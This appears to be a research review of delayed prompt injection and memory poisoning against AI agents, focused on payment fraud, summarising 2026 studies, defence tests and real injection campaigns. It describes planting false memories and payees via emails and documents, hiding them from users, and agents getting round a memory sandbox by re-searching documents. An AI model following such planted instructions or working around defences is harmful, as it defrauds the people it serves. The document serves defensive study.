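Starting a new conversation removes an injected instruction that exists only in the old one, but not one saved in the agent's memory. Clearing the memory doesn't remove an instruction from a conversation that is still open.

Retrieval can act as a trigger even when the injected text contains no condition. The false address in the email assistant's memory had no condition attached, but it affected only messages to one colleague. An attacker who plants a false fact about a rare event, such as the account for a yearly tax payment, gets a long delay without writing a condition.

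### How many reported attacks persist?

Brodt and colleagues counted persistence in 12 of the 21 attacks reported in 2025 and January 2026, and in none of the three from 2023. For 2024, their table shows it in five of the twelve attacks, although their text also gives six.

In six of the twelve, the text sat in emails, documents or similar content until the agent fetched it. Four used the stronger kind of persistence, with the text in a memory or something else the agent loads automatically. One spread through software repositories. The last survived only within a single session, so it doesn't meet the paper's definition of persistence, which requires the text to last across sessions.

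The figure is good evidence that persistence is feasible in many commercial products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and several coding assistants. It isn't an estimate of how often criminals make injected instructions persist, because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, and most were demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to publish attacks that go further than earlier ones.

### What companies and criminals have tried

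The best evidence of memory poisoning outside research comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found that 31 companies had used 50 different prompts to try to plant recommendations in assistants' memory. The companies put the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in, which asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

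All 31 were real businesses from more than a dozen industries, including one security vendor. Free software for making such buttons was advertised as a way to grow a site's presence in AI memory. One financial blog wanted assistants to treat it as the main source on cryptocurrency and finance in future conversations. This is close to what a thief wants from an old payee, because the company gains trusted status first and benefits from it later.

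However, Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. Results varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some behaviours previously reported in its own Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who signs a multimillion contract because of a poisoned recommendation is invented. The method also works only if the user clicks, whereas an email assistant may read a hostile message unprompted.

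Criminals have gone after money more directly, but apparently without delaying their attacks. In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, published twelve examples of web pages with instructions for visiting AI agents. Four were meant to make the agent spend money, whether on a subscription, a donation, a pair of running shoes or a $5,000 PayPal transfer. Others contained instructions to delete databases, approve a scam advertisement or print the word "cabbage" five million times.

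None of the twelve cases, as Unit 42 describes them, involved writing to an agent's memory or waiting for a later request. They were meant to work as soon as an agent read the page. One page used a short timer to reveal its hidden text only after a security scanner was likely to have finished, but this delay was aimed at the scanner and left nothing in the agent.

Unit 42 graded the attacks by the attacker's intent because it had little information about which ones succeeded. It knew of no confirmed case in which the advertisement trick had fooled a working review system.

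Other companies have found similar pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* covers two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented, including a payment scam disguised as software documentation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google searched a collection of 2–3 billion web pages a month for injected instructions and found real examples. An attacker targeting a particular company's agent would probably send the instruction by private email, where a search of public pages would not find it.

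### Has anyone stolen money with a delayed injection?

There seems to be no publicly documented theft in which an instruction stayed in an agent and later caused it to move someone's money. The one real-money loss that Brodt and colleagues highlight happened in November 2024, when someone messaged an AI agent called Freysa directly and persuaded it to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. That attack did not rely on an instruction persisting in the agent. Freysa was also a public game that invited people to try this, so the loss is a poor example of theft.

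Princeton University researchers planted false memories in agents that handle cryptocurrency, and warned that the same weakness could affect agents with access to bank accounts. ITPro reports an analysis by the security company Forcepoint in which a poisoned page or document plants a fake vendor or support contact that the agent presents as fact months later. An attacker could use a fake vendor to redirect a payment.

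The lack of cases is somewhat reassuring, but it has ordinary explanations. Few people have let an agent make payments, and some banks, such as OCBC, block outside agents altogether. Criminals can also still make plenty of money by phoning people. The method may be rare because easier ones work, as with payees that thieves plant in bank accounts.

A theft could also have happened without anyone identifying it. Schneider points out that if an agent saves summaries of emails for several weeks without recording where each came from, it may be impossible to tell later which email caused a problem. A business that found it had paid the wrong account might see only that its agent had followed its instructions and that a supplier was still unpaid, so it would probably report an ordinary invoice scam.

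## How often do delayed injections work in tests, and which defences stop them?

There is no documented theft to study, so the best evidence comes from researchers who attack agents they control. Their 2026 tests leave little doubt that a planted instruction can survive into a later session and change what an agent does. The attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, ranged from zero to 100% depending on the model, the memory system and the task, so it is hard to say how often these attacks work.

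### From a document to a later action

Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage separately for six models, imitating how products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini present documents and memories to the model. They built 700 pairs, each combining an ordinary document, such as a news article or legal filing, with a false memory to plant. The false memory was about the user's preferences or beliefs in 500 pairs and about how the agent should act in the other 200. Using an automated search, they found attack wording that worked across many documents without being rewritten for each one.

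To test later use of false memories, the researchers mixed them with harmless ones and began a new conversation without the original document. The table covers the memories about actions, and its last two columns are for later requests on a related subject.

| Model | Stored the false memory | Memory retrieved later | Agent acted on it, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
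| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The paper's headline figure of 60–89% comes from the last column, so it excludes attacks that failed at an earlier stage. Across all stages, the attack succeeded in 3–66% of tests with related requests. Multiplying Claude Sonnet 4.6's three rates gives about 3.7%, close to the bottom of that range. Claude's protection came almost entirely from not storing the false memory. Once it had stored one, it acted on it more than half the time.

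False preferences were easier to plant, with GPT-5.5 storing 99.8% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 storing 64.2%. Across the six models, 41–74% of these attacks worked from start to finish when the later request was related.

When the later request was unrelated to the false memory, the overall success rate was at most 5%. This offers limited reassurance, because a false account number for a supplier needs to come up only when the user pays that supplier.

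The design of the memory system also affected how often models stored false memories. All six models' rates fell when a separate program, instead of the model, chose what to remember. For memories about actions, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 91.5% to 46.5%. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer false memories in a Claude-style or Gemini-style set-up, so part of its high rate comes from the product around the model.

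Pulipaka and colleagues then tried some attacks on public websites. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. These results are good evidence that the attack works on real products. But the researchers had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so the results don't show how often a new attack would work.

### Storing an instruction without acting on it

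An agent first decides whether to store an instruction it reads in a document. In a later session, while working on something else, it decides whether to follow that instruction. These decisions depend on different information, so a model can get one right and the other wrong. Leong (2026) tested them separately in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*.

Each attack took four sessions. In the first, the user asked the agent to find compliance rules in a company's documents and save them. One document was a fake compliance notice that told the agent to copy outgoing email to an outside address. Two unrelated sessions followed. In the fourth, the user asked for a draft of a project update. Between sessions, the software erased the conversation but kept the agent's memory.

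Leong first screened 18 open models, whose weights anyone can download, running each one ten times. Eleven stored the instruction and followed it every time, and one followed it in half its runs. Four always stored it but never followed it, and two never stored it.

The results for 29 commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show how easily a test can make an agent look safe. In 40 runs each, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually stored the attacker's address but never sent anything to it. However, the user had asked only for a draft, and the three models sent any email at all in only one of the 120 runs.

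Leong repeated the test with a request to write and send the update, and supplied the content. In 20 runs each, GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker every time, Haiku 4.5 six times and GPT-5.6-sol five times, so the stored instruction had already been usable in the earlier test. The follow-up added both permission to send and extra content, so we can't tell which caused the change.

The wording of the stored note also seemed to matter. With GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku 4.5, the attack succeeded in 11 of the 17 runs where the agent had saved a plain instruction to forward email, and in none of the 23 runs where it had saved a warning, a reminder to verify the rule, or nothing about the address. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that agents should record doubts about a source along with the information.

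In the first version of the study, the memory tool scrambled what the agent saved, so GPT-5.1 appeared to resist the attack in all ten runs. With the tool fixed, the attack succeeded in all ten. A low success rate can mean that the agent is safe, that it had no chance to do harm in the task, or that the test is broken.

### Why did five of six defences fail?

Leong's largest experiment tested six defences on nine open models. Each model did 40 attack runs and 40 control runs with each defence, and the same number with no defence, for a total of 5,040. Leong chose models that had proved vulnerable, and all nine stored the instruction in every attack run, so the experiment tests only whether a defence stops the agent from acting on it.

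| Defence | What it does | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.6% |
| Minimiser | Trims the user's request to its relevant parts | 88.9% |
| Sanitiser | Searches the user's request for injected instructions | 88.9% |
| RAG Sanitiser | Uses a small classifier to check retrieved documents | 88.9% |
| RAG LLM Judge | Uses a small language model to check retrieved documents | 88.9% |
| Prompt Hardening | Adds security rules to the agent's own instructions | 77.8% |
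| Memory Sandbox | Removes the tool that reads saved notes | 11.1% |

The Minimiser and Sanitiser failed because neither examined the document that contained the attack. The user's request was harmless, so improving detection in the text they did check wouldn't help.

The fake notice reached both document checkers, but neither ever flagged it. The classifier's developer had only 60 examples to build and test it with, and the notice read like a normal company rule. The judge was a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter replacement did no better. Three much stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each flagged the notice in 50 out of 50 trials and raised no false alarms on harmless documents.

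Checking documents therefore looks worthwhile if the checker is good enough. But Leong tested the stronger models on the same notice 50 times, which is much weaker evidence than testing them on 50 different attacks. Leong also didn't test them as part of a working agent.

The added security rules told agents not to email addresses that the user hadn't provided in the current session. The whole drop from 88.6% to 77.8% came from one model, and a later test didn't reproduce that model's vulnerability without the rules. Seven of the other eight models ignored the rules, and the eighth hadn't sent the email even without them.

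Leong tested a more specific rule on two commercial models, telling them not to follow any forwarding instructions from memory. GPT-5.1 followed the rule in all 50 runs, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini in none of its 50. Simply labelling the retrieved memory as unvalidated had no effect on either model.

### What did the sixth defence do?

Memory Sandbox lets the agent save notes and see their names but stops it from reading their contents, so the defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack. This cut the attack success rate to zero for eight of the nine models.

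Blocked from reading the note, the ninth model searched the company's documents again, found the original fake notice and followed it. Leong couldn't reproduce that result, but other models got around the defence in the same way. Mistral Large 3 did so in 39 of 40 runs, gpt-oss-120b in 22 and GLM-5 in 13. GPT-5.1 did so in 74 of 99 runs, but in none of 538 when Leong also removed its document search. The GPT-5.1 runs predate the memory-tool fix, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the agent's logs show that it found the notice by searching again.

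The defence also takes away most of the benefit of memory. An assistant that can't read its notes can't remember a customer's address or a changed deadline. Leong found no loss of performance on a simple email task that didn't need memory, but didn't measure how much performance drops on tasks that do.

A less drastic version lets the agent read its notes but removes any email address the user hasn't mentioned in the current message. In tests on three models, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero. The filter doesn't check documents, and an attacker could get past it by disguising the address. Still, it seems more practical because the agent keeps most of its memory.

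The 5,040 runs provide less evidence than 5,040 independent tests would, because Leong used settings that made each model's answers almost identical from run to run. Forty runs of one model are closer to one observation than to 40. The document store also held only three documents, two of them malicious, so the agents were almost certain to find the attack. The experiment is good for comparing where defences fail, but it gives a poor estimate of how often an attack would work in a real company.

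### Keeping false memories out

A defence can also act earlier, by stopping the agent from saving the false memory. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four kinds of added instructions meant to do this. A plain warning not to save memories from outside content worked perfectly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.4 still stored 96.8% of false preferences.

The researchers then used an automated method to improve the warning, which cut storage of false preferences to 6.2% or less on every model when the attack didn't adapt. When they let the attack adapt, Kimi's rate rose to 64.6% and DeepSeek's to 25.2%.

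Combining a plain warning with markers around outside content worked better. Even against the adaptive attack, four of the six models stored at most 3% of false preferences, but GPT-5.4 stored 26.4% and DeepSeek 56.4%. So a company would have to test the defence on the exact model it uses, and retest it after changing models.

Torres and colleagues tested a stricter filter against their attack, GhostWriter. They attacked five memory systems, each running on four models, and ran each of 16 scenarios five times for every combination. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the malicious messages, and the average activation rate was about 60%.

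ChatGPT, used as a detector, caught 85% of messages that gave the agent direct orders, but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. DataFilter, a model trained specifically to detect prompt injection, caught none of either kind. This matters for payments because an attacker can present a false bank account number as a fact instead of giving an order.

The paper's own defence, AM-Sentry, checks more than a memory's wording. In its strictest form, a language model scores each possible memory on seven points, including who sent it and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. Another check screens memories when the agent retrieves them. Together, the two checks cut the attacks' average success rate to below 12% on three of the models and to 20% on the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, with little loss of usefulness in a simulated office.

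Those are good results for a defence that leaves the agent's memory working, but Torres and colleagues tested AM-Sentry only against an attacker who didn't know about it. Kimi's jump from 6.2% to 64.6% under an adaptive attack is a good reason to expect it to do worse against a determined attacker.

Developers also can't rely on a memory system to lose the malicious part when it summarises a conversation. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed hidden trigger phrases that resemble names, because memory systems tend to preserve names when they rewrite text. The attack succeeded 95% of the time in the best case, and it remained effective against paraphrasing and filters for unusual text. The attacker also has to get the agent to read the trigger phrase later.

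### One email, with no sign to the user

If an agent tells its user about a new memory, the user can delete it. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no sign of it in its reply, and later behaved as the attacker wanted.

In tests of a method called MemGhost, the attacker could send only one email and never saw the agent's response. The researchers trained a language model to write such emails by having it practise on a local copy of an agent. On 56 cases not used in training, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running GPT-5.4. It succeeded 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

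These agents also work while the user is away, so the user may have no conversation where they could notice something odd. Zhang and colleagues report that MemGhost also stayed effective against defences that filter the input, change the model or restrict the surrounding system.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that a model that resists one attack well may be highly vulnerable to another, so each of these figures may apply only to the attack tested. The model stored only 6.5% of the action memories in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, but it was much more vulnerable to MemGhost. MemGhost planted facts and preferences, which are easier to plant than actions, and it used emails written by a model trained for the purpose.

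### When the instruction is already there

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) found it difficult to make the coding agents Claude Code and Codex write malicious instructions into their own memory files, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. So they put the text there themselves, as a user might by copying a configuration file from an online forum.

Each combination of model and goal was tested ten times, and the results varied widely between goals. Claude Opus 4.7 never exposed the user's private login key, but it installed an outdated, vulnerable software package in nine of ten trials. GPT-5.5 also never exposed the key, but it recommended the attacker's chosen credit card in all ten trials.

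A refusal didn't necessarily remove the danger. In several consecutive sessions, Opus 4.7 refused to expose the key but left the instruction in the file every time. If the user later switched to a cheaper model, that model might follow it. GPT-5.2 didn't install the vulnerable package, but it moved the instruction into a more trusted file.

One successful attack could also make the next one easier. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the key-exposing code in 60% of first sessions and in all later ones. Gadgil and colleagues think the rate rose because the code was already in the project by then and looked like normal practice, much as an earlier payment makes a payee look familiar to a bank.

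More recent results with memory files are more encouraging. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) tried to push agents towards insecure code with malicious files. They tested Claude Code with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the coding agent OpenCode with two other models. Across 36 tasks, the files changed the share of secure answers by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Writing insecure code is a different goal from exposing a key, so the gap between the studies may reflect the task as well as the newer models. Agents still sometimes wrote vulnerable code after identifying the file as an attack.

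### How long does a planted instruction last?

Most of these tests used the planted text in the next session or soon afterwards. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed it for much longer in *MemoryDojo*. They built 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions and used them to test five memory systems. The agents handled office work, travel, banking and team messages. In the banking tasks, the attacker tried to make the agent transfer $10 to the attacker's account.

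The main tests used GPT-5.6-Luna and limited each agent to one kind of work. After the researchers refined the attack for each memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 30–71% of sequences. The attack affected a smaller share of later tasks, 9–46%. These figures combine all four kinds of work, so they don't show the rates for bank transfers alone.

In longer, mixed sequences, agents using four of the memory systems followed the instruction less often after 30 sessions than in the first ten. The exception was Letta, which keeps part of its memory in view in every session. Agents using it followed the instruction about 15% of the time throughout.

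The attack also worked less often when an agent had already stored about 50 harmless conversations, because the planted text had to compete with many other notes. The success rate against Letta fell to zero. With another system, Memora, the agent followed the planted instruction in only 5.3% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45% of sequences.

Those two Memora figures allow a rough check on how much repeated chances help an attacker. If each later task had independently carried a 5.3% chance of success, about 59% of sequences of these lengths would have included at least one success. For a third system, A-MEM, the same calculation gives about 55%, but the actual figure was 31%. Repeated chances help, but less than they would if each were independent.

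Planted text can also multiply. An agent that follows a false instruction may save a record of doing so, which creates a second malicious note. In more than half of the main-test sessions where Letta retrieved planted text, it retrieved both the original and newer notes derived from it. Deleting the original would leave the newer notes in place. Yang and colleagues didn't test any defences.

None of these studies reports leaving an instruction in place for real hours or days. They counted the wait in sessions, which a computer can run one after another. GhostWriter did simulate a five-day work week, but this was before the attack, to fill the memory with harmless notes.

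An idle day should make little difference to a stored note's effect, because neither the text nor the model changes. In ordinary use, though, the agent would add new notes, the memory system might merge or delete old ones, and the company might replace the model. Researchers could test this by planting a harmless marker in working assistants, with their users' permission, and checking whether it still had an effect after a day, a week and a month.

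### Why the rates can't be averaged

| Study | What it tested | Attacker's access | Size of test | Result without an added defence | Wait before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Six models | A document the agent reads | 700 storage tests, 400 tests of later use | 3–66% from start to finish (actions, related requests) | A new conversation |
| Leong | Nine open models | Documents in a company store | 5,040 runs, half with an attack | 88.6% sent email to the attacker | Two sessions |
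| Zhang and colleagues | Two main agent set-ups | One email | 56 cases | 87.5% and 71.4%, unseen by the user | A new session |
| Torres and colleagues | Five memory systems, four models | One email or calendar invitation | 16 scenarios, five times per combination | 98% stored, 60% activated | A later request |
| Gadgil and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex, four models | Text already in memory files | Ten trials per combination | 0–100% | None, or one session |
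| Wang and colleagues | Several memory systems | Conversation or outside content | Various | Up to 95% | A later request with the trigger |
| Yang and colleagues | Five memory systems, mainly GPT-5.6-Luna | One tool result | 155 sequences in all | 30–71% succeeded at least once (main tests) | Up to 59 sessions |

The figures in the results column can't be meaningfully averaged because the studies set up their attacks and reported success differently. Gadgil and colleagues started with the malicious text already in memory, while Zhang and colleagues had to plant it there with one email without the user noticing. Yang and colleagues gave the attack many chances and counted it as successful if it worked once. Wang and colleagues' 95% is their best result, while Torres and colleagues' 60% is an average over strong and weak models.

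Leong also selected models because they were vulnerable, and several teams refined their attacks until they worked well. Both are sensible ways to find weaknesses, but they make the success rates higher than a careless attacker would achieve. A skilled attacker who targets one agent might do better than the published rates.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. We can be fairly confident that Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored fewer false memories than GPT-5.5 under the same attack, or that filtering the user's request did nothing against an instruction in a document. But MemGhost's 87.5% and GhostWriter's 60% come from different studies, so we can't conclude from them that MemGhost is the stronger attack.

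Newer versions have since replaced most of the commercial models in these tests, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The replacements are not necessarily safer. In Leong's tests, GPT-5 sent email to the attacker in one of ten runs, and its successor, GPT-5.1, did so in all ten.

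## Which of these strategies could a patient prompt-injection attacker reproduce?

An instruction that persists in an AI agent's memory reproduces only part of a patient thief's strategy. Bartnett's thief rang the call centre, learned about the seven-day rule, came back after the seven days had passed and satisfied the representative. An attacker who has planted text in an agent may have sent one email and be unable to do anything more.

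The verdicts in the table assume an attacker who can put text in front of the agent but can't log in to the account, read the agent's memory or talk to its user. "Demonstrated" means researchers have made the strategy work in tests, since there is no public record of a real theft by such an attacker. "Plausible" means the necessary pieces exist but no published test has put them together. "Unsupported" means there is no good evidence that the strategy would work.

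| Strategy | What the human thief needed | What an injected instruction has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Continued access and an owner who didn't notice | Stored text that needs no further work | Demonstrated across sessions, but not across real days or a bank's delay |
| Acquiring trusted status | One login to add a payee and another to use it | An agent that updates contacts or payees itself | Demonstrated for an email address, plausible for a payee |
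| Using the owner's device | Malware, remote access or a copied browser | A session that the owner opened | Demonstrated for email, plausible for payments |
| Reassuring the owner | A caller who could answer questions | Text written in advance | Demonstrated for hiding a false memory, plausible for a fixed explanation, unsupported for live coaching |
| Getting the owner to pay | A convincing story, sometimes over weeks | Influence over recommendations and prepared payments | Demonstrated for recommendations, plausible for payments |
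| Switching to an undelayed action | Knowledge of what the delay left out | The agent's tools, which the attacker can't see | Plausible |

### Waiting and trusted status

Waiting is the easiest strategy for a prompt-injection attacker to reproduce. The thief in Bartnett's case changed her password, and her husband noticed within a week that he couldn't log in. An injected note can stay in storage without changing anything in the bank account, so the owner may have no sign of trouble until the agent adds a payee.

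Fraunhofer IIS's *The Hidden Threat of Dormant Injections in Long-Term LLM Agents* describes early experiments on agents that do financial tasks. Planted instructions stayed dormant until a condition was met, then reliably influenced the agents' decisions, whichever model the agents ran on. But Fraunhofer gives no success rates, so this is only weak evidence that the attack would work on payments.

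An agent can also act too early, a mistake a human thief can avoid by checking the date. In Leong's main experiment, the agent was supposed to email the attacker in the fourth session. When Leong added security rules, one model, Qwen-3-32B, found the fake notice again and sent an email in the third session in all 40 runs. An early email still reaches the attacker, but a bank would refuse an early payment to a payee still in its waiting period, and the refusal might alert the owner.

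The false email address that Torres and colleagues planted is close to a fake payee, but a fake payee takes an extra step because the bank keeps its own payee list. A false account number in the agent's memory has no effect until the agent adds it to that list or enters it in a payment.

Knowing the victim's business helps too. Torres et al. distinguish outsiders, who have only public information, from people such as employees and vendors, who know colleagues' names and current projects. A criminal reading a supplier's email would be almost as well informed as such people, and might know which invoice was due next.

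### Acting as the owner

Criminals had to infect a phone or copy a browser to look like the account's owner. A hijacked agent already acts in a legitimate session, so it never triggers a delay that applies only to new devices.

How much this helps the attacker depends on how the agent connects. An agent that uses the owner's logged-in browser may look much like the owner to the bank. An agent that uses an official connection has its own credentials, so the bank can give it fewer permissions than the owner has. *Meow’s AI Agent Banking Security Architecture* (Arvanaghi, 2026) describes this approach at Meow, an American business banking company that gives each agent a separate key with its own permissions. An attacker who hijacks an agent there gets that agent's permissions, which can be narrower than the owner's.

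### Persuading the owner

An agent may be the owner's main source of information about a hold, so a hijacked one could mislead the owner about it. In the closest test, MemGhost saved a false memory without any sign of it in the agent's reply, but hiding something is easier than talking a worried person out of cancelling. Mr A's caller could hear the bank ask about an invoice and prepare him to answer, but text written weeks earlier can't adapt to the bank's questions.

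Getting the owner to pay may be easier, because the owner already wants the agent to handle the bills. *AI Agents and Automated Payment Scheduling* (Arvanaghi, 2026) gives an example in which a Meow customer approves five payments totalling $4,747 with one tap. The example lists each vendor's name, the amount, the payment method and a short note, but no account numbers, so a payment that named the right supplier but went to the wrong account would look normal.

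As an earlier safeguard, Meow's agent compares the bank details on each invoice with a list of approved vendors, and flags an unknown vendor instead of preparing a payment. The attacker would first have to get the false details onto that list. If that worked and the owner approved the payment, the theft would look much like an ordinary invoice scam, and the bank might treat the payment as authorised.

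### An action that skips approval

Mercury, another American business banking company, lets customers connect assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to their accounts. Mercury's *Security best practices* says that a person must approve every payment the agent requests, even if the customer's own policy wouldn't require it. But an agent with the right permissions can approve an employee's expense claim, which Mercury then pays without a separate approval. Mercury warns that injected instructions could cause an agent to do this.

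Mercury pays these claims in a batch at 1:49 p.m. Eastern time each weekday. The company has nine minutes to notice if the agent approves a claim at 1:40 on a Tuesday, but almost three days if it does so at 2:00 on a Friday. The batch sometimes leaves as much time as a security delay would, but it isn't meant to give anyone a chance to object.

A stranger would have trouble profiting from this gap, because the money goes to the person who submitted the claim. The agent can submit claims only in its user's name, and Mercury lets users approve their own claims only if the company allows it or has just one administrator. The gap is more useful to a dishonest employee who inflates a claim, or to a criminal who has taken over an employee's account.

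A human thief can explore an account to find a gap like this. A prompt-injection attacker has to name the right action in advance or rely on the agent to find it. Agents sometimes work around obstacles on their own. Several of Leong's models searched the company's documents again when they couldn't read their notes, and Meta's Muse kept trying after OCBC's site blocked it. But none of them was looking for a way to move money that the bank had forgotten to delay.

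### What the attacker can't see

Pulipaka et al. and Leong both tested attacks in which the attacker can't see what the agent does after reading the planted text. If no money arrives, this attacker can't tell whether the agent ignored the email, lost the note or is still waiting for the right request. A thief with the owner's password, however, can log in and check whether the payee is active.

The attacker also can't adapt the planted text if the bank lengthens its delay or asks for an extra document. Rehberger got around this by making ChatGPT check a web page for new instructions, but that creates internet traffic that a company can notice and block.

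The agent also has to retrieve the right text twice, once so that it adds the payee and again after the wait so that it pays. If each retrieval worked 95% of the time, both would work about 90% of the time. If the later request were so different that the second retrieval worked only 20% of the time, both would work only 19% of the time.

The bank makes the second step easier by keeping the payee on its list. The agent then needs only a reason to pay it, such as a genuine invoice from the supplier the attacker is impersonating.

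The attacker can make up for some of these weaknesses by sending the same email to many companies, whereas a phone fraudster can coach only a few victims at a time.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an agent read invoices, add payees and make payments. The company's bank delays each new payee by 24 hours and alerts the owner. An attacker emails false bank details for one of the company's suppliers.

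For the theft to succeed, the agent has to store the details, add the payee and later pay it, and the owner has to miss the alert. If each of the agent's steps has a one-half chance of success, the owner misses one alert in ten, and all four are independent, then:

P(theft) = ½ × ½ × ½ × 1/10 = 1.25%

That is about 12 thefts for every 1,000 agents. If each theft brought in £11,000, roughly the average payment in British invoice scams, the attacker would get about £137,500 from 1,000 emails. So a low success rate could still be profitable, but the attacker would need to find 1,000 companies whose agents have these powers.

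The chances of one half are illustrative. The result would be about 0.16% using the lowest storage rate for actions in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests (6.5%) and about 2.4% using the highest (97%).

Without the delay, the agent could add the payee and pay it as soon as it read the email. The theft would need only those two steps and would succeed 25% of the time. The delay lowers that to 1.25%, because needing to store the details halves the chance and the owner's alert cuts it by a factor of ten. If the alert never reached the owner, the delay would only halve the success rate, to 12.5%.

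### What if the failures are correlated?

The 1.25% figure assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the one before. The steps are probably not independent, because a model that readily stores an attacker's instruction may also be more likely to follow it.

Suppose half the agents are gullible and have a 90% chance of completing each step, while the others have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is still one half, but the gullible agents often complete all three steps. The table uses the same averages throughout, including one missed alert in ten.

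| How the chances are related | Thefts per 1,000 agents |
|---|---|
| All four are independent | 12 |
| Half the agents are gullible and half are resistant | 37 |
| The agent's three steps all succeed or all fail together | 50 |
| Half are gullible, and their owners miss 19% of alerts while other owners miss 1% | 69 |
| All four are as closely related as possible | 100 |

The case in the fourth row could happen if the companies that give their agents the most freedom are also the least attentive to alerts. The total can't exceed 100 because 900 of the 1,000 owners would stop the theft.

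Correlation can also protect the company. Some of Leong's agents saved a warning along with the attacker's address, which completed the first step but seemed to make the last one less likely. An owner whose agent rarely adds payees may also take an alert about a new one more seriously. If this kind of correlation is strong enough, the number of thefts could fall well below 12.

The companies' results may also be correlated with each other. If all 1,000 agents use the same model, an attack might work on every agent or on none. In the third row, the average of 50 could come from an even chance of 100 thefts or zero. A single model update could then protect or expose all these companies at once.

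### What can payment agents do in late 2026?

Payment agents differ widely in what they can do without a person's approval.

| Product | What the agent can do without approval | What happens with a new payee |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury's official connection | Approve expense claims and edit records | The agent can't add one |
| Unofficial Mercury connector | Send payments, if the company's rules allow it | The agent can add one |
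| Meow | Make transfers, if the customer turns on full autonomy | The invoice agent flags an unknown vendor |
| Ramp | Create bills and carry out some card payments | New bank details can trigger an alert |
| Aion Agent | Make payments under a standing order | A person approves payments outside standing orders |

None of these companies advertises a fixed wait for new payees like DBS's 12 hours. They rely mainly on approvals, vendor lists and fraud alerts, though the banks behind them may have unpublicised checks. The invoice example therefore fits an agent connected to a bank with Singapore-style delays better than it fits these American products. Such connections may be rare for now, since OCBC blocks outside agents.

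An agent's permissions can also depend on which software connects it. Mercury's official connection, still in beta, can pay only existing recipients. But *mercury_add_recipient*, a page in Glama's directory of such tools, describes an unofficial connector that lets an agent add recipients. Glama says the connector's payments go out immediately or wait for approval, depending on the company's rules. A company could therefore wrongly assume that its agent has the official limits.

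At Meow, the account holder normally approves each payment by text message. Crawford (2026) reports in *Inside the Meow MCP Server* that the approval window is 60 minutes by default and that payments above a threshold, typically $50,000, need two approvals.

If the owner misses the message, the payment doesn't go out, so the attacker needs the owner to approve it by mistake. If approvers wrongly accepted 30% of fraudulent payments, the success rate in the invoice example would be 3.75%. If they accepted 1%, it would be about 0.13%.

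Arvanaghi expects an approver to notice an unfamiliar recipient, an unusual amount or a missing purchase order. That should stop many crude attacks, but it may not stop a payment for the usual amount in a familiar supplier's name. Checking the records may not help either if the agent also keeps the books. Mercury's connection can enter a supplier's bill immediately, so an approver might check a suspicious payment against a bill that the hijacked agent created.

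Ramp, which sells company cards and bill-payment software, gives its agents tasks that are more routine. They can read an inbox and turn invoices into draft bills, and for some invoices they enter a card number in the vendor's payment portal on the due date. Ramp says creating a bill automatically doesn't bypass the customer's approvers.

Vendors still get less scrutiny if they are older and have been used before. Ramp won't create a bill automatically if the vendor has little history or the bill has an unresolved fraud warning. In its general advice to companies, Ramp says low-value, low-risk invoices can be approved automatically. A patient criminal posing as a vendor could try to build a history with small bills.

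New or changed bank details can trigger a yellow or red warning, according to Ramp's *Bill Pay Fraud*. An employee can dismiss the warning and continue, but must give a reason if it is red. Ramp recommends checking with the vendor through another channel first.

### Payments that run without a person

Payments that don't need approval are the most useful to a patient attacker. Meow's full autonomy mode lets an agent make transfers immediately. Arvanaghi suggests using it for a fixed payroll list or for small recurring bills from approved vendors, and advises companies to test the agent with malicious invoices and emails first. Elsewhere, Meow is more cautious and says there is no public confirmation that the platform pays any invoice without human approval, so customers should check which payments their own account allows.

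Aion, a finance platform for businesses, launched a payment agent on 2 November 2026. AI AdValorem's *The AI Finance Desk* (2026) reports that a person must sign in to approve each payment and can't do so by typing "yes" in a chat. The only exception is a payment under a standing order with a set payee, limit and schedule.

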